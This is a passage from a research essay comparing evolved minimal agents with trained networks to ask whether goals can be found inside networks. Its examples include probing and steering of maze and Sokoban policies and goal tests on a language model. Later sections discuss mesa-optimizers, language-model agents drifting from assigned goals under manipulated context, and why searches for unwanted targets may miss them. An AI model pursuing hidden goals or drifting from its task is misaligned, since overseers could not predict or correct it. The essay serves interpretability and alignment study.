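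While the agent feeds on food 1, store 1 fills and store 2 drains, until the network responds to the smell of food 2 and the agent leaves. When Agmon held the stores fixed, the agent never left. The switch therefore depends on a loop in which the network controls movement, movement determines what the agent eats, eating changes the stores, and the stores affect the network.

The loop doesn't yet explain why the agent stays long enough to eat a proper meal. If it always headed for the food it had less of, it would leave food 1 as soon as the two levels were equal. When it reached food 2, it would turn back after the first mouthful, and it would waste most of its time travelling.

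One remedy is a network with two attractors, which would keep the agent on its present course until the stores differed by a large amount. But position can have the same effect. Imagine an agent that heads for whichever food has the larger value of

(10 − level of the store)/(distance)².

The agent sticks to one food at a time without storing any choice. When it is circling 5 units from the centre of food 1, and food 2 is about 50 units away, food 1 smells 100 times as strong as food 2. If store 2 has dropped to 5, the agent won't leave until store 1 reaches 9.95. Once it leaves, each step makes the smell of food 2 stronger and the smell of food 1 weaker, so it keeps heading towards food 2.

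Agmon's chapter leaves open which of these explanations is right for the evolved agent, or whether both are. A plot of the interneurons' activity shows two separate regions, one for each food, but that doesn't prove there are two attractors, because the interneurons also receive different smells and nutrient levels in the two cases. Buckley and colleagues' agents had already produced two behaviours with a single attractor. A direct test would be to put the agent midway between the foods with equal stores and start its interneurons in a state recorded on the way to one food, then repeat this with a state recorded on the way to the other. If the agent went to a different food each time, the network would be maintaining the commitment. If it went to the same food both times, the commitment would have to come from the stores and the agent's position.

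Iizuka writes that a preference "is not located anywhere in the agent's cognitive architecture" but constrains behaviour and is in turn shaped by it. This claim is based on a model agent with two ways of seeking light, which evolution linked to two separate regions of its neural state space. The claim is half right for Agmon's agent. No single part produces the whole pattern of feeding and leaving, but an experimenter can choose which food the agent seeks by setting two numbers.

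### A reading is not a setpoint

The agent's two nutrient levels are like the room temperature a thermostat measures, not the temperature it is set to. They are easy to mistake for goals because they are inside the agent and changing them redirects it. Similarly, holding a thermostat's thermometer in ice water can keep the heating on without changing the set temperature.

A brief change would distinguish the two. If someone added 3 units to store 1 during a meal, the agent should leave food 1 earlier but at about the same store level, and it should behave as before on later visits. Changing a setpoint would alter the level at which it leaves on every visit.

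The closest thing to a setpoint in this agent would be whatever determines that leaving level. In a CTRNN, it could depend on the bias of a nutrient-sensing neuron, which sets the level at which the neuron responds most strongly, or on several weights and biases together. Agmon doesn't identify a single parameter that determines it. In the imaginary agent, the 10 in the formula is a reference level for both stores, but the leaving level also depends on the other store and on how far away the other food is.

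Swapping the connections from the two nutrient sensors should redirect the agent more drastically. When store 1 ran low, the agent would seek food 2, which does not refill store 1. It would stay at food 2 and starve, even though its other store was full and all of its steering still worked.

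## Trained networks in which researchers have looked for the goal

Agmon's two-food agent has 14 neurons, and it is still unclear what sets the level at which the agent leaves a meal. The networks in which AI researchers have looked for goals are far larger, with millions or billions of parameters. Researchers train most of them by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the score, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to improve it. As in artificial evolution, only the score guides the process.

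### Reading and editing activations

Nobody can draw a phase portrait of a network this size, so researchers usually read its activations (the output values of its units) with a probe and then edit them. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score

lₖ = wₖ · g,

where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of weights fitted to examples. The answer with the highest score is the probe's reading. A powerful probe may work out the answer for itself from whatever reaches it. One control is therefore to train a second probe on the network's raw input. If that one does just as well, the first has revealed little about the network.

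Researchers edit a network's activations to test whether the network uses the information the probe detects. They can set activations to zero, replace them with activations from a run on a different input (called patching or resampling), or add a fixed list of numbers to them (called steering). Fitzpatrick's kicks to single neurons were edits of this general kind.

An edit can redirect an agent that stores no target, such as the light-seeker. If an experimenter kept replacing its two readings with those it would get from a lamp elsewhere, it would go to where that lamp would be. To show that a network stores its target, the experimenter also has to test whether the edited state would persist and keep guiding the network in the absence of the thing it tracks.

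### The maze solver and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained a network with 3.5 million parameters to find a piece of cheese in a maze. At every step, the network receives a picture of the whole maze and moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

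Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied about 5,000 mazes in which the route to the cheese and the route to the corner diverge at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Three distances predicted its choice correctly in 82.4 per cent: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the square where the routes diverge to the cheese, and the number of steps from that square to the cheese. The straight-line distance from that square to the cheese helped to predict the choice even after allowing for the number of steps, although only the number of steps matters for an efficient route.

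About halfway through its layers, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. In 11 of them, Mini and colleagues found a patch of activity that moves with the cheese. In each of 200 mazes, they replaced the values in these 11 channels with those from another maze. The network's most likely move where the routes split changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

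Mini and colleagues also tried a much smaller edit, setting one activation out of 32,768 to +5.5. The network then often went to the part of the maze that corresponded to that activation instead of to the real cheese. To measure this, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move along the direct path to a chosen square. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares with the cheese removed, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

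These are probabilities per move, not success rates for whole paths. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the network would follow the path without a detour only about 1.3 per cent of the time, and at 0.695 about 2.6 per cent. The edits worked less well for squares further from the route to the top right corner. Placing the cheese itself on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must also respond to cheese in ways that the 11 channels don't cover.

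Another edit helps to interpret the channels. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the network was running. This made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved as if the cheese had been hidden. Adding the difference instead did not make the network more likely to head for the cheese. If the difference measured how strongly the network was driven towards cheese, adding it should have had some effect, so it looks more like information about where the cheese is.

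When an experimenter fixes the channels' values in a maze without cheese, the channels do stand in for the cheese. But the network normally recomputes them from each picture, so they would stop marking the cheese's location as soon as it disappeared from view. Mini and colleagues call the network's goals "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". The evidence suggests that the network has a distributed record of where the visible cheese is, and that its later layers dispose it to approach whatever that record marks.

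The top right corner would be a better test of whether the network stores a target, because nothing in the picture marks it. Mini and colleagues identified no channels for the corner, but they made the network more likely to go there by adding the difference between its activations in two versions of a maze, one of which had a path reaching further into the corner. Subtracting the same difference did not make the network less likely to go there. So far, the network seems to have a disposition to head for the corner that depends on the picture of a maze to produce the behaviour.

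### What followed the cheese edits

Several of the same researchers also applied this kind of edit to language models, and others developed it further. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) orders these methods by how much the edit depends on the model's current state. The earliest, from 2023, add a fixed vector at a fixed strength. Later ones adjust the strength as the model generates text, switch the vector on only for certain prompts, or learn an edit that scales with the model's state. The most complex steer the activations back towards the region they normally occupy.

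That last refinement addresses a weakness of editing as evidence. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of edit push activations outside the range that the network produces by itself. Such an edit can activate pathways that are normally inactive, and so appear to confirm a mechanism the network doesn't ordinarily use. The +5.5 edit may have this problem, because Mini and colleagues tuned the value by hand on one maze to get a strong effect. Their resampling experiment is less likely to have it, because the copied values came from real mazes, although the combination with the rest of the network's activity may still have been unusual.

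### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that plays Sokoban well, although they didn't build planning into it. The network has three layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move. Each pass is called a tick.

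Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for every square of an 8 × 8 board, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The probes could also predict that either event would never happen. Each probe received only the 32 activations at one square, but did far better than probes given the raw board. When drawn over the whole board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

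Bush and colleagues then made the player stand still for five moves at the start of a level. The board didn't change, so the network's input was constant, but the decoded plan kept improving over the 15 ticks. An evolved agent such as the one-neuron leg stops doing anything useful when its input is held constant. The decoupled network, by contrast, does much of the planning by itself as its internal state changes during the transient.

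To test whether the plan guides the player, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player to the boxes, and 200 more with a short and a long route for pushing a box to its target. Without edits, the network took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" at the squares of the short route, and its vector for a direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they did the same with vectors from untrained probes.

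| Layer edited | Player takes the long way: trained probe | Untrained probe | Box goes the long way: trained probe | Untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely among the untrained probes. Their partial success isn't surprising, because in a level with only two routes, almost anything that disrupts one may send the player along the other.

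In the edits counted as successful, the boxes still ended up on their targets, and only how they got there changed. The experiment therefore shows that the network contains an editable plan, but it doesn't show where, if anywhere, the network stores the aim of putting boxes on targets.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues at FAR.AI in Berkeley examined similar networks in more detail. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), they reported finding a plan in the network that predicted moves about 50 steps ahead. They also saw the player pace in circles at the start of some levels, which might look aimless but gave the network more ticks before it had to commit itself.

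Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) showed in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the plan can be read directly from the network's memory channels, without a probe. Of the 96 channels, 59 mark the squares where a box or the player will move, each usually for one direction of movement. When the researchers wiped these channels' memory at each step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percentage points. Wiping the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 points, and wiping a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3.

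Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to force a different next move in 10,000 situations. Editing the channels for box movement succeeded in 86.3 per cent of cases, and using the corresponding probe succeeded in 82.5 per cent. For the player's own movement, the rates were 53.2 per cent for the channels and 20.7 per cent for the probe. They attribute the gap to the probes also putting weight on channels that only correlate with the plan. Editing the channels that hold just the next move had the highest success rate, 99.7 per cent, but this is weak evidence about planning because those channels sit next to the output, like motor neurons.

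Researchers can trace how the network builds a plan by examining its weights. Some weights activate squares beside each box and each target. Others copy the activity one square onwards, so one path grows forwards from a box while another grows backwards from a target. A wall produces negative activity, which spreads back along the path and erases it. When two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the slightly stronger one remains.

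This process also explains why the network prefers short routes. Paths grow by only a few squares per tick, so the shorter one connects first and is chosen. Taufeeque and colleagues could exploit this timing to make the player take the longer of two routes. They found that activity was no weaker for longer paths, even though the training score deducted 0.1 for every step. The preference comes from the network's dynamics, and the network stores no value for path length that an experimenter could find and change.

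The researchers conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The evidence that the network plans internally is very strong, but the evidence that it has a goal separate from the planning is weaker. Eight of the channels mainly mark the positions of targets, boxes and the player, but these positions are visible on the board. Wiping the 37 channels, which include these eight, caused only a small loss. This doesn't show that the target positions are unimportant, because the network could read them off the board again at once.

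The plan meets the strict definition of a stand-in because it represents moves that haven't happened yet, and it is localized in identifiable channels. The tendency to plan towards targets seems to lie in the weights that start paths at targets, and it operates only when the board has targets on it. A further test would be to write a false target into the target channels and see whether the player pushes a box to it.

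### A language model on a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran similar tests on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model received a text grid in which letters marked its position and the goal, and a symbol marked walls. It reasoned in writing, chose one move, and received the updated grid. The grids measured 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on each side. Wall density ranged from 0 (an open grid) to 1 (a maze without loops) in steps of 0.2.

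The model chose an optimal move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. Accuracy fell from 100 per cent without walls to 66.6 per cent at the highest wall density. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model does fairly well by Nagel's first mark, which is reaching the same end from different starting points.

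Arghal and colleagues also added objects that might distract the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Overall, 97.2 per cent of its moves were optimal. Of the rest, 75 per cent headed towards the key, though some would have done so by chance. In a third layout, with two equally short routes, the model took the one with a useless key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

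They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The instructions may also have contributed, since they explained what keys do and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. Repeating the runs with a plainer prompt, or with an equally useless object that the prompt didn't discuss, would help separate the two explanations.

### What the probes found and what the patches changed

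Arghal and colleagues read the model's activations just before it began reasoning and just before it gave its answer. They used probes to classify each square as agent, goal, wall or empty. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe classified 39.1 per cent of squares correctly, and a small neural network classified 75.7 per cent correctly. Depending on grid size, the neural-network probe correctly labelled 83 to 99 per cent of the goal squares and 72 to 100 per cent of the agent's squares, but it also gave these labels to many neighbouring squares. This may be partly because it was trained on extra copies of the rarer kinds of square, which would lead it to predict them too often. Its single best guess was still, on average, less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids.

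Reasoning made the map harder to decode, with accuracy falling from about 75 to 60 per cent, but it made the next move easier to decode. A decoder trained to predict the model's coming moves got the first one right 41.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 per cent after it. For sequences of five or more moves, the decoder was more accurate before reasoning than after, but even then it got the first five moves all correct in only 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing.

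The decoded map might explain some of the model's mistakes, if a move that is wrong on the real grid is right on the map. This was true of 57.9 per cent of the non-optimal moves on average. But the real grid was still the better guide to the model's behaviour, since 86.9 per cent of its moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5 per cent on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues got higher figures by allowing several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes any move more likely to count as correct.

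The researchers also intervened on the model's activations in a smaller set of experiments on 7 × 7 grids. They took pairs of grids that called for different moves and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once did change it, both at the part of the text that contained the grid and immediately before the answer. But copying every layer over the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, and copying every layer just before the answer is close to giving it a different answer, so neither result shows where in the model a target might be represented.

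Even a successful edit to the decoded goal position would have needed careful interpretation. The letter for the goal was in the prompt at every step, so a probe that finds its position shows that the model keeps track of a fact about the world. The same probe also finds walls, which nobody would call the model's goal. Rajcic and Søgaard object to probing for goals on more general grounds. It would be more informative to keep the grid the same and tell the model to avoid the goal letter, or to go to the key instead. A state that tracked the destination under each instruction would be a much better candidate for a goal representation.

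### Changing the model's reasoning

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, followed up this work with the same model on one 9 × 9 layout with a key and a door. They stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. Its choice typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the model also stated this choice in its reasoning, it usually did so hundreds of words later.

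When the researchers added a sentence to the text saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to that choice every time its probability for the move it would otherwise have made was below 0.7. Even when that probability was 0.95 or more, it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases. Adding a neutral sentence changed the model's choice in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

Changing activations had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues worked with the activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far (tokens are the pieces of text, often whole words, that a language model processes). They could predict quite well from these activations how decided the model was. Adding a vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as adding a random vector of equal size. Replacing the entire state of the 12 tokens with that from another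 run succeeded in 20.8 per cent of cases.

The model may still use its internal states despite these results. An accurate reading of how decided the model is needn't give control over what it will decide. The model can also reread the rest of its reasoning, which the edit didn't change. That text works as an external memory, like the body position of a strongly embodied size-comparison agent, and resetting only a small part of the network leaves that memory intact.

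In both studies, the target is specified in the prompt, which contains an editable instruction to reach the goal letter. The evidence so far suggests that the network itself holds a distributed record of the grid and a disposition to act on instructions, but that the prompt has to supply the destination.

### A navigator and its maze as one system

The maze solver, the Sokoban player and the language model can all observe their whole surroundings. Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, studied a recurrent agent that sees only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it, in random mazes of 10 × 10 squares. Whenever it reaches the goal, it returns to the start with its 128 memory units unchanged, so on the next lap it can use what it has learned. It reached the goal in 96 per cent of 10,000 new mazes.

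The training was closer to artificial evolution than to ordinary gradient descent. In each round, Li and Liu tested 100,000 randomly altered copies of the network and moved its parameters towards those of the better ones.

They describe the agent and its maze with a discrete version of Beer's pair of equations:

hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, o(qₜ)) and qₜ₊₁ = m(qₜ, a(hₜ)).

Here q is the agent's square, o(q) is what it sees from there, h is the state of its memory units, and a(h) is the move it makes. After several laps, q and h go through the same values on every lap. This closed path in the state space, to which nearby paths converge, is a limit cycle, the same type of attractor as a steady walk.

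To check whether the cycle is an attractor, Li and Liu disturbed the state slightly and measured the Lyapunov exponent λ, the rate at which a small disturbance grows or shrinks. After t steps, the disturbance is about exp(λt) times its original size, so a negative λ means it fades. Li and Liu mention values between −0.1 and −0.4 for mature cycles, but the values they plot for the trained network cluster around −0.004. At that rate, a disturbance takes about 170 steps to halve, which is many laps of such a small maze. In an untrained network, λ was about +0.028 and disturbances doubled in about 25 steps. The trained agent's cycle seems to be an attractor, though perhaps a weak one.

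The researchers also repeatedly played the network a recording of what it had seen on a good lap, starting it from random states. It tended to settle into the same cycle, which they take as evidence that the agent has internalized its strategy. But the recording already contains the views along the right path, in the right order. Any network whose starting state stops affecting its activity would also fall into a repeating pattern when driven by a repeating input. The replay shows that the network can follow the cycle when it is given the views from the maze, but not that it could produce the cycle without them.

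### Which part of the memory matters

Li and Liu then compared the memory units with the agent's paths. They turned each path into an image of 21 × 21 pixels and used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the units and the weighted sum of the pixels that correlate most strongly, then a second such pair, and so on. The first ten pairs all had correlations above 0.8. In a control network, whose memory was random except for what was needed to produce the right moves, only the first few pairs correlated strongly. The later pairs are therefore better evidence than the first few that training has organized the memory around the shape of the path.

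In their introduction, Li and Liu state that disturbing these dimensions of the memory doubled the length of the agent's paths and halved its success. The experiments they describe in detail instead measure how long the agent takes to settle on a good route, which was usually about 250 steps. When they gave the agent the memory state from a successful route in advance, it took about 50. It still took about 50 when they kept only the dimensions that correlated with the paths and randomized the others. When they randomized the correlated dimensions instead, the time went back to 250.

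The advantage therefore comes from the correlated dimensions, which seem to hold information the agent would otherwise have to learn by exploring. Since the agent can't see the goal from most squares, its memory has to help it return there, as the stored r does in the dark. This favours a distributed record of a route rather than a location, with the maze completing the route by supplying the next view at every step. Moving the goal after several laps would help to show what the record contains. An agent that went to the old place first, even from an unfamiliar starting square, would probably have stored a location.

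### Language-model agents in a closed loop

Several papers from 2026 extend this way of thinking to language models that use tools and read the results. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes these agents in terms borrowed from cybernetics. The agent's context, which is the text it has accumulated so far, is the state of the system. The model is the regulator, and the tool results are the feedback. The paper also discusses goal drift, in which the original task loses influence as the context gets longer.

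A thermostat's setpoint is separate from its temperature readings, so new readings can't alter it. A language-model agent's task, however, is written in the same text to which every action and result is added, so the agent can start pursuing something else without any change to the network.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested this with agents that had to maximize the profits of a fictional hedge fund. Most recent models kept to the goal when the experimenters pressured them to abandon it, but many drifted when the experimenters manipulated the context they had to continue from. Such context had a quite different effect in a second setting, where the agents triaged emergency-room patients. For these agents, the evidence suggests that the goal is written in one place outside the network, and that their tendency to follow it depends on the rest of the context and on the task.

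One could describe a stable goal in such an agent as an attractor, and drift as an escape from its basin. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) examines this idea in a simpler setting, where a model's output becomes part of its next input. It stresses that the recurrence involves both the model and a rule for updating the text, which may add each output to the earlier text or replace that text with it. The experiments insert varying amounts of outside text and measure how much it takes to move the loop permanently from one basin to another. Because the model chooses its words partly at random, some switches would have happened without the inserted text and have to be discounted.

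This is the same test as flicking the marble in the bowl, except that the disturbance is text. It can show that a loop returns to a pattern after a disturbance, but not why. Beer could explain his circle-catcher's behaviour using its equations, but nobody has usable equations for the loop. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes unwanted content that persists in an agent's context in terms of attractors. It presents this account as an interpretation rather than a theorem, because nobody has verified the necessary conditions for real language models.

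## What the evolved agents imply for finding goals inside trained networks

The evolved agents give people who search trained networks for goals a reason to be careful about what they conclude. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Some agents reach their targets robustly, from many starting points and despite disturbances.
2. In some of these agents, the coupled system of network, body and environment determines the endpoint, and no internal part stands for it.
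3. Large trained networks may work in the same way.
4. So failing to find a localized goal in a network doesn't show that there is none to worry about.
5. And finding an internal state that correlates with a target doesn't show that this state steers the network.

The light-seeker's extra neuron, which has no output connections, is enough on its own to establish the warning about correlates. The warning about failed searches needs all three premises, and the word "may" makes it easy to miss how much that warning depends on the third.

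Suppose there is an even chance that a network steers towards an unwanted target. Suppose also that 90 per cent of networks that do so store the target in one place, and that a search finds 90 per cent of these stored targets and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the network has an unwanted target falls from 50 to about 16 per cent. If only 30 per cent of such networks store the target in one place, it falls only to about 42 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why we need to know how common the evolved agents' way of working is among large networks, not just whether it is possible.

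### Whether an attractor is enough for a goal

The first premise is easy to satisfy if a goal is, as Heylighen holds, an attractor far from equilibrium, which a system can hold only while energy or material flows through it. *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, a project page from CLEA, his research centre in Brussels, adds that the system must be resilient. A convection cell, the circular flow in a heated liquid, doesn't count because a slight drop in the temperature difference can destroy it, even though it is far from equilibrium. CLEA also holds that a living system can be goal-directed without any explicit internal representation of its goals.

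Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, object that the rule that excludes the marble in the bowl also excludes simulated systems with no energy variable, however rich their behaviour. It would exclude most of the evolved agents too. Nothing in the light-seeker's equation, for example, corresponds to energy. Pointing out that a real robot obeying the equation would need a battery doesn't solve this, because a motor that kept rocking the bowl would also need one, and it wouldn't give the marble a goal.

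Nagel later tried another way to exclude the marble, which Bedau also examines. He required that the system's own structure, and not just the laws of nature, make the corrections balance the disturbances. Watt's governor meets this condition, because its arms stop regulating the engine if someone unhitches them. But the marble also meets it, because it stops returning to the centre if someone shatters the bowl.

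The remaining option is to accept, as Babcock and McShea do, that the marble has a minimal goal. Bedau objects that a faulty system would then have the wrong goal, because its goal would be whatever state the fault leads to. This is awkward in biology, where a diseased kidney is still supposed to regulate water. It is closer to an advantage for someone inspecting a trained network, who wants to know which state the network will actually reach if training has gone wrong.

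It seems more useful to ask which disturbances a system can overcome than whether it has a goal. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* treats going round obstacles as a hallmark of intelligent behaviour, including when that means moving away from the destination for a while. The maze solver does this routinely, but the marble can't, and neither can the light-seeker, which would stop at the first wall. The first premise is therefore true, but "robustly" covers a wide range, and most of the evolved agents are near the bottom of it. They provide little evidence that an agent without a stored target could get round the obstacles people would put in the way of a dangerous AI system.

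### Whether the goal belongs to the agent

Barandiaran and Moreno, in *On What Makes Certain Dynamical Systems Cognitive*, consider Beer's programme one of the best tools available, but they don't think it produces agents with purposes of their own. An experimenter decides which behaviour would be interesting and writes a score that rewards it. The goal of a thermostat or a guided missile is also defined externally, and remains "completely extraneous to the mechanism that achieves it". In their view, selection doesn't change this, just as breeding cars for their colour would not give the cars the purpose of pleasing their owners.

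A living cell pumps chemicals through its membrane, which keeps their concentrations at the levels its reactions need, and those reactions rebuild the membrane. If the pumping fails, the cell ceases to exist. Its goal state is therefore a condition of its own existence and does not depend on an observer. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly distinguishes a target that a designer assigns from a bias towards self-preservation that comes from how a system is organized.

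Barandiaran and Moreno set an even stricter standard for calling something cognitive. They describe a dog that barks at its owner because he smells different today. Barking doesn't help the dog survive, but it is a response to a break in the dog's habit of recognizing him. An experimenter could evolve a robot that reacts to a familiar object with an unfamiliar smell, and its behaviour would match the dog's. But the robot would lack what they think cognition requires, a web of habits that the nervous system works to keep coherent.

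This is a serious objection to calling the goal the agent's own, but it weakens the argument about trained networks much less. A missile hits its target even though the target is extraneous to its mechanism. People worried about where a system will end up, and how hard it will be to deflect, don't need to settle whether the goal is really the system's.

One also cannot learn the goal by reading the score, because the score covers only the conditions under which the experimenter applied it. Agmon's two-food agent was selected for survival, yet it moves in tight circles when both its stores are nearly empty. The maze solver was rewarded in training for reaching cheese, yet it sometimes heads for an empty corner. The score explains how such behaviour arose, but the network and its surroundings determine what happens in conditions that training never included.

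Barandiaran and Moreno suggest selecting agents for how well they stabilise a variable that would decay without the agent's own activity. Agmon's agent comes close, since it has to keep eating. But it dies only because a rule in the simulation removes it when a store is empty, and the food doesn't replace any part of its network.

### Agents that store a target and agents that don't

The light-seeker satisfies the second premise by construction, because it consists only of a subtraction and a multiplication. For Beer's circle-catcher, the support comes from an analysis of velocity fields, which explain where the agent goes without assuming a stored destination. The analysis might have missed a representation spread over several neurons.

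Cool and colleagues add a case in which nobody designed or selected the behaviour. Lenia is a grid of cells in which a single rule sets each cell's next value from its present value and those around it. Some patterns in the grid hold together and travel like small creatures. The researchers blocked off regions of the grid so that nearby cells received no information from them. They then released four creatures in ten such environments, facing in each of 360 directions. Contact with a blocked region can destroy a creature. Three of the four tended to turn away in time, while the fourth usually died.

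To find out why, they placed a permanent blocked patch of 3 × 3 cells at each point of each creature's body. A patch on the right generally turned the creature left, and a patch on the left turned it right. The creature's shape recovers after the disturbance because the shape is the attractor, but nothing restores its heading. Avoidance is therefore a side effect of how the creature repairs itself, and the creature has no separate controller in which to look for a representation of danger.

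Other agents in the literature do store something. The disembodied size-comparison agents keep a trace of the first object, and the agents that travel blind to a falling object must retain something about where it was. So the second premise is true only of some agents, and which ones depends largely on the task.

### What the theorems about models prove

Conant and Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Two later theorems that build on this idea might seem to rule out capable agents with no internal representations. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a different version of the claim. They point out that the original proof covers only regulators that aren't needlessly complex, and that Beer's circle-catcher looks like a counterexample to the general claim.

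Their agent and environment change in discrete steps without randomness. An observer first chooses which joint states of agent and environment count as success, and these form the good set. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a trap, which is a set of joint states that the system never leaves once it starts there. The observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the trap. Each sensor reading changes the agent's state and so updates the belief. The belief stays true because the system stays in the trap.

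For example, suppose a thermostat switches the heating on when it reads 20 °C or less and off when it reads 21 °C or more. The room warms by one degree a minute with the heating on and cools by one degree a minute with it off. An observer who counts 19 to 25 °C as success would interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is between 21 and 25 °C. If the observer counted 15 to 30 °C as success instead, the same two states would mean "15 to 20" and "21 to 30". A heater that is always on has only one state. If it happens to keep the room between 19 and 25 °C, the first observer would always interpret that state as the belief that the room is somewhere in that range.

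Virgo and colleagues answer the apparent counterexamples by arguing that every good regulator has a model, but that the model may be trivial. They also stress that the observer supplies the good set, although the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real features of the system. The theorem therefore yields beliefs about the environment but takes the goal as given.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, get a more substantial model by assuming a more capable agent. Someone gives the agent a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n subgoals, and the agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the highest probability that any agent could achieve. The environment has finitely many states, the agent observes all of them, and it can get from any state to any other. Let P be the probability that a given action leads from one particular state to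 another. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who knows what the agent would do under each goal can calculate P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and an agent that always does as well as possible, the error is at most about 0.07. An agent with δ = 0.9 does far worse than the best possible, but if it maintains that standard over 10,001 subgoals, the error is at most about 0.02. For a rare event with P = 0.001 and n = 101, the bound for an agent that always does as well as possible is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so such an agent may know almost nothing about rare events.

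The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observing which one it pursues. In a simplified version, a robot will try a sticky door 100 times and can aim to open it either at most k times or more than k times. If a competent robot switches goals when k reaches about 70, the door probably opens on about 70 per cent of attempts.

Richens and colleagues also prove that this fails for agents that care only about the next step. Even if such an agent chooses perfectly, its choices give no information about the probabilities. The light-seeker doesn't meet the conditions of the main theorem either, because it pursues only one thing and can't take instructions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to less general agents.

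The theorem identifies information spread over the agent's choices under many goals, but doesn't locate it in any part of the network. The theorem is therefore compatible with a model that no probe of a single layer would detect. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticizes the use of "world model" for anything from a learned simulator to a video generator. Richens and colleagues use the term to mean knowledge of how actions change the world, which is more than a map of its present state. The map of the grid that Arghal and colleagues decoded from a language model is not a world model in this sense.

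A world model is also different from a goal, since two taxi drivers with identical knowledge of a city can be driving to different addresses. Richens and colleagues explain that a planner combines a model and a goal to get a policy (a rule for choosing actions), whereas their method combines a policy and a goal to get a model. Because the goal is supplied from outside, the theorem can't show whether the agent also has one of its own.

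### Scale, absent targets and instructions

The theorem makes it harder to imagine a very general agent as a larger light-seeker, which gives some reason to doubt the third premise. Most of the evolved agents have fewer than 25 neurons, and a network that small may do without a stored target because it has little room for one. A large network, however, can spread a target over thousands of units or reach the same outcome in several ways, so a search is more likely to miss a target even if the network has one.

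Most of the time, many of the evolved agents can sense what they are pursuing, but a language-model agent arranging a meeting for next month can't guide its actions by sensing the meeting. Tasks of this kind are representation-hungry, and the Sokoban networks, which have to plan pushes well before making them, contained plans that researchers could edit.

The strongest reason to doubt the analogy is that trained networks can follow instructions. If one network in the same surroundings goes to different places under different instructions, something in the coupled system must differ between the runs. With two possible targets, the difference could be just a switch that reverses the sign of k in the light-seeker, which selects a behaviour without describing a destination. With a thousand targets, the difference has to carry about ten bits, and storing a separate behaviour for each target would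 be very inefficient. A network trained on many instructions is therefore likely to have a state that specifies the target, unless the instruction itself remains available to it. A language model's prompt does remain in its context, so even here the specification may be partly outside the network.

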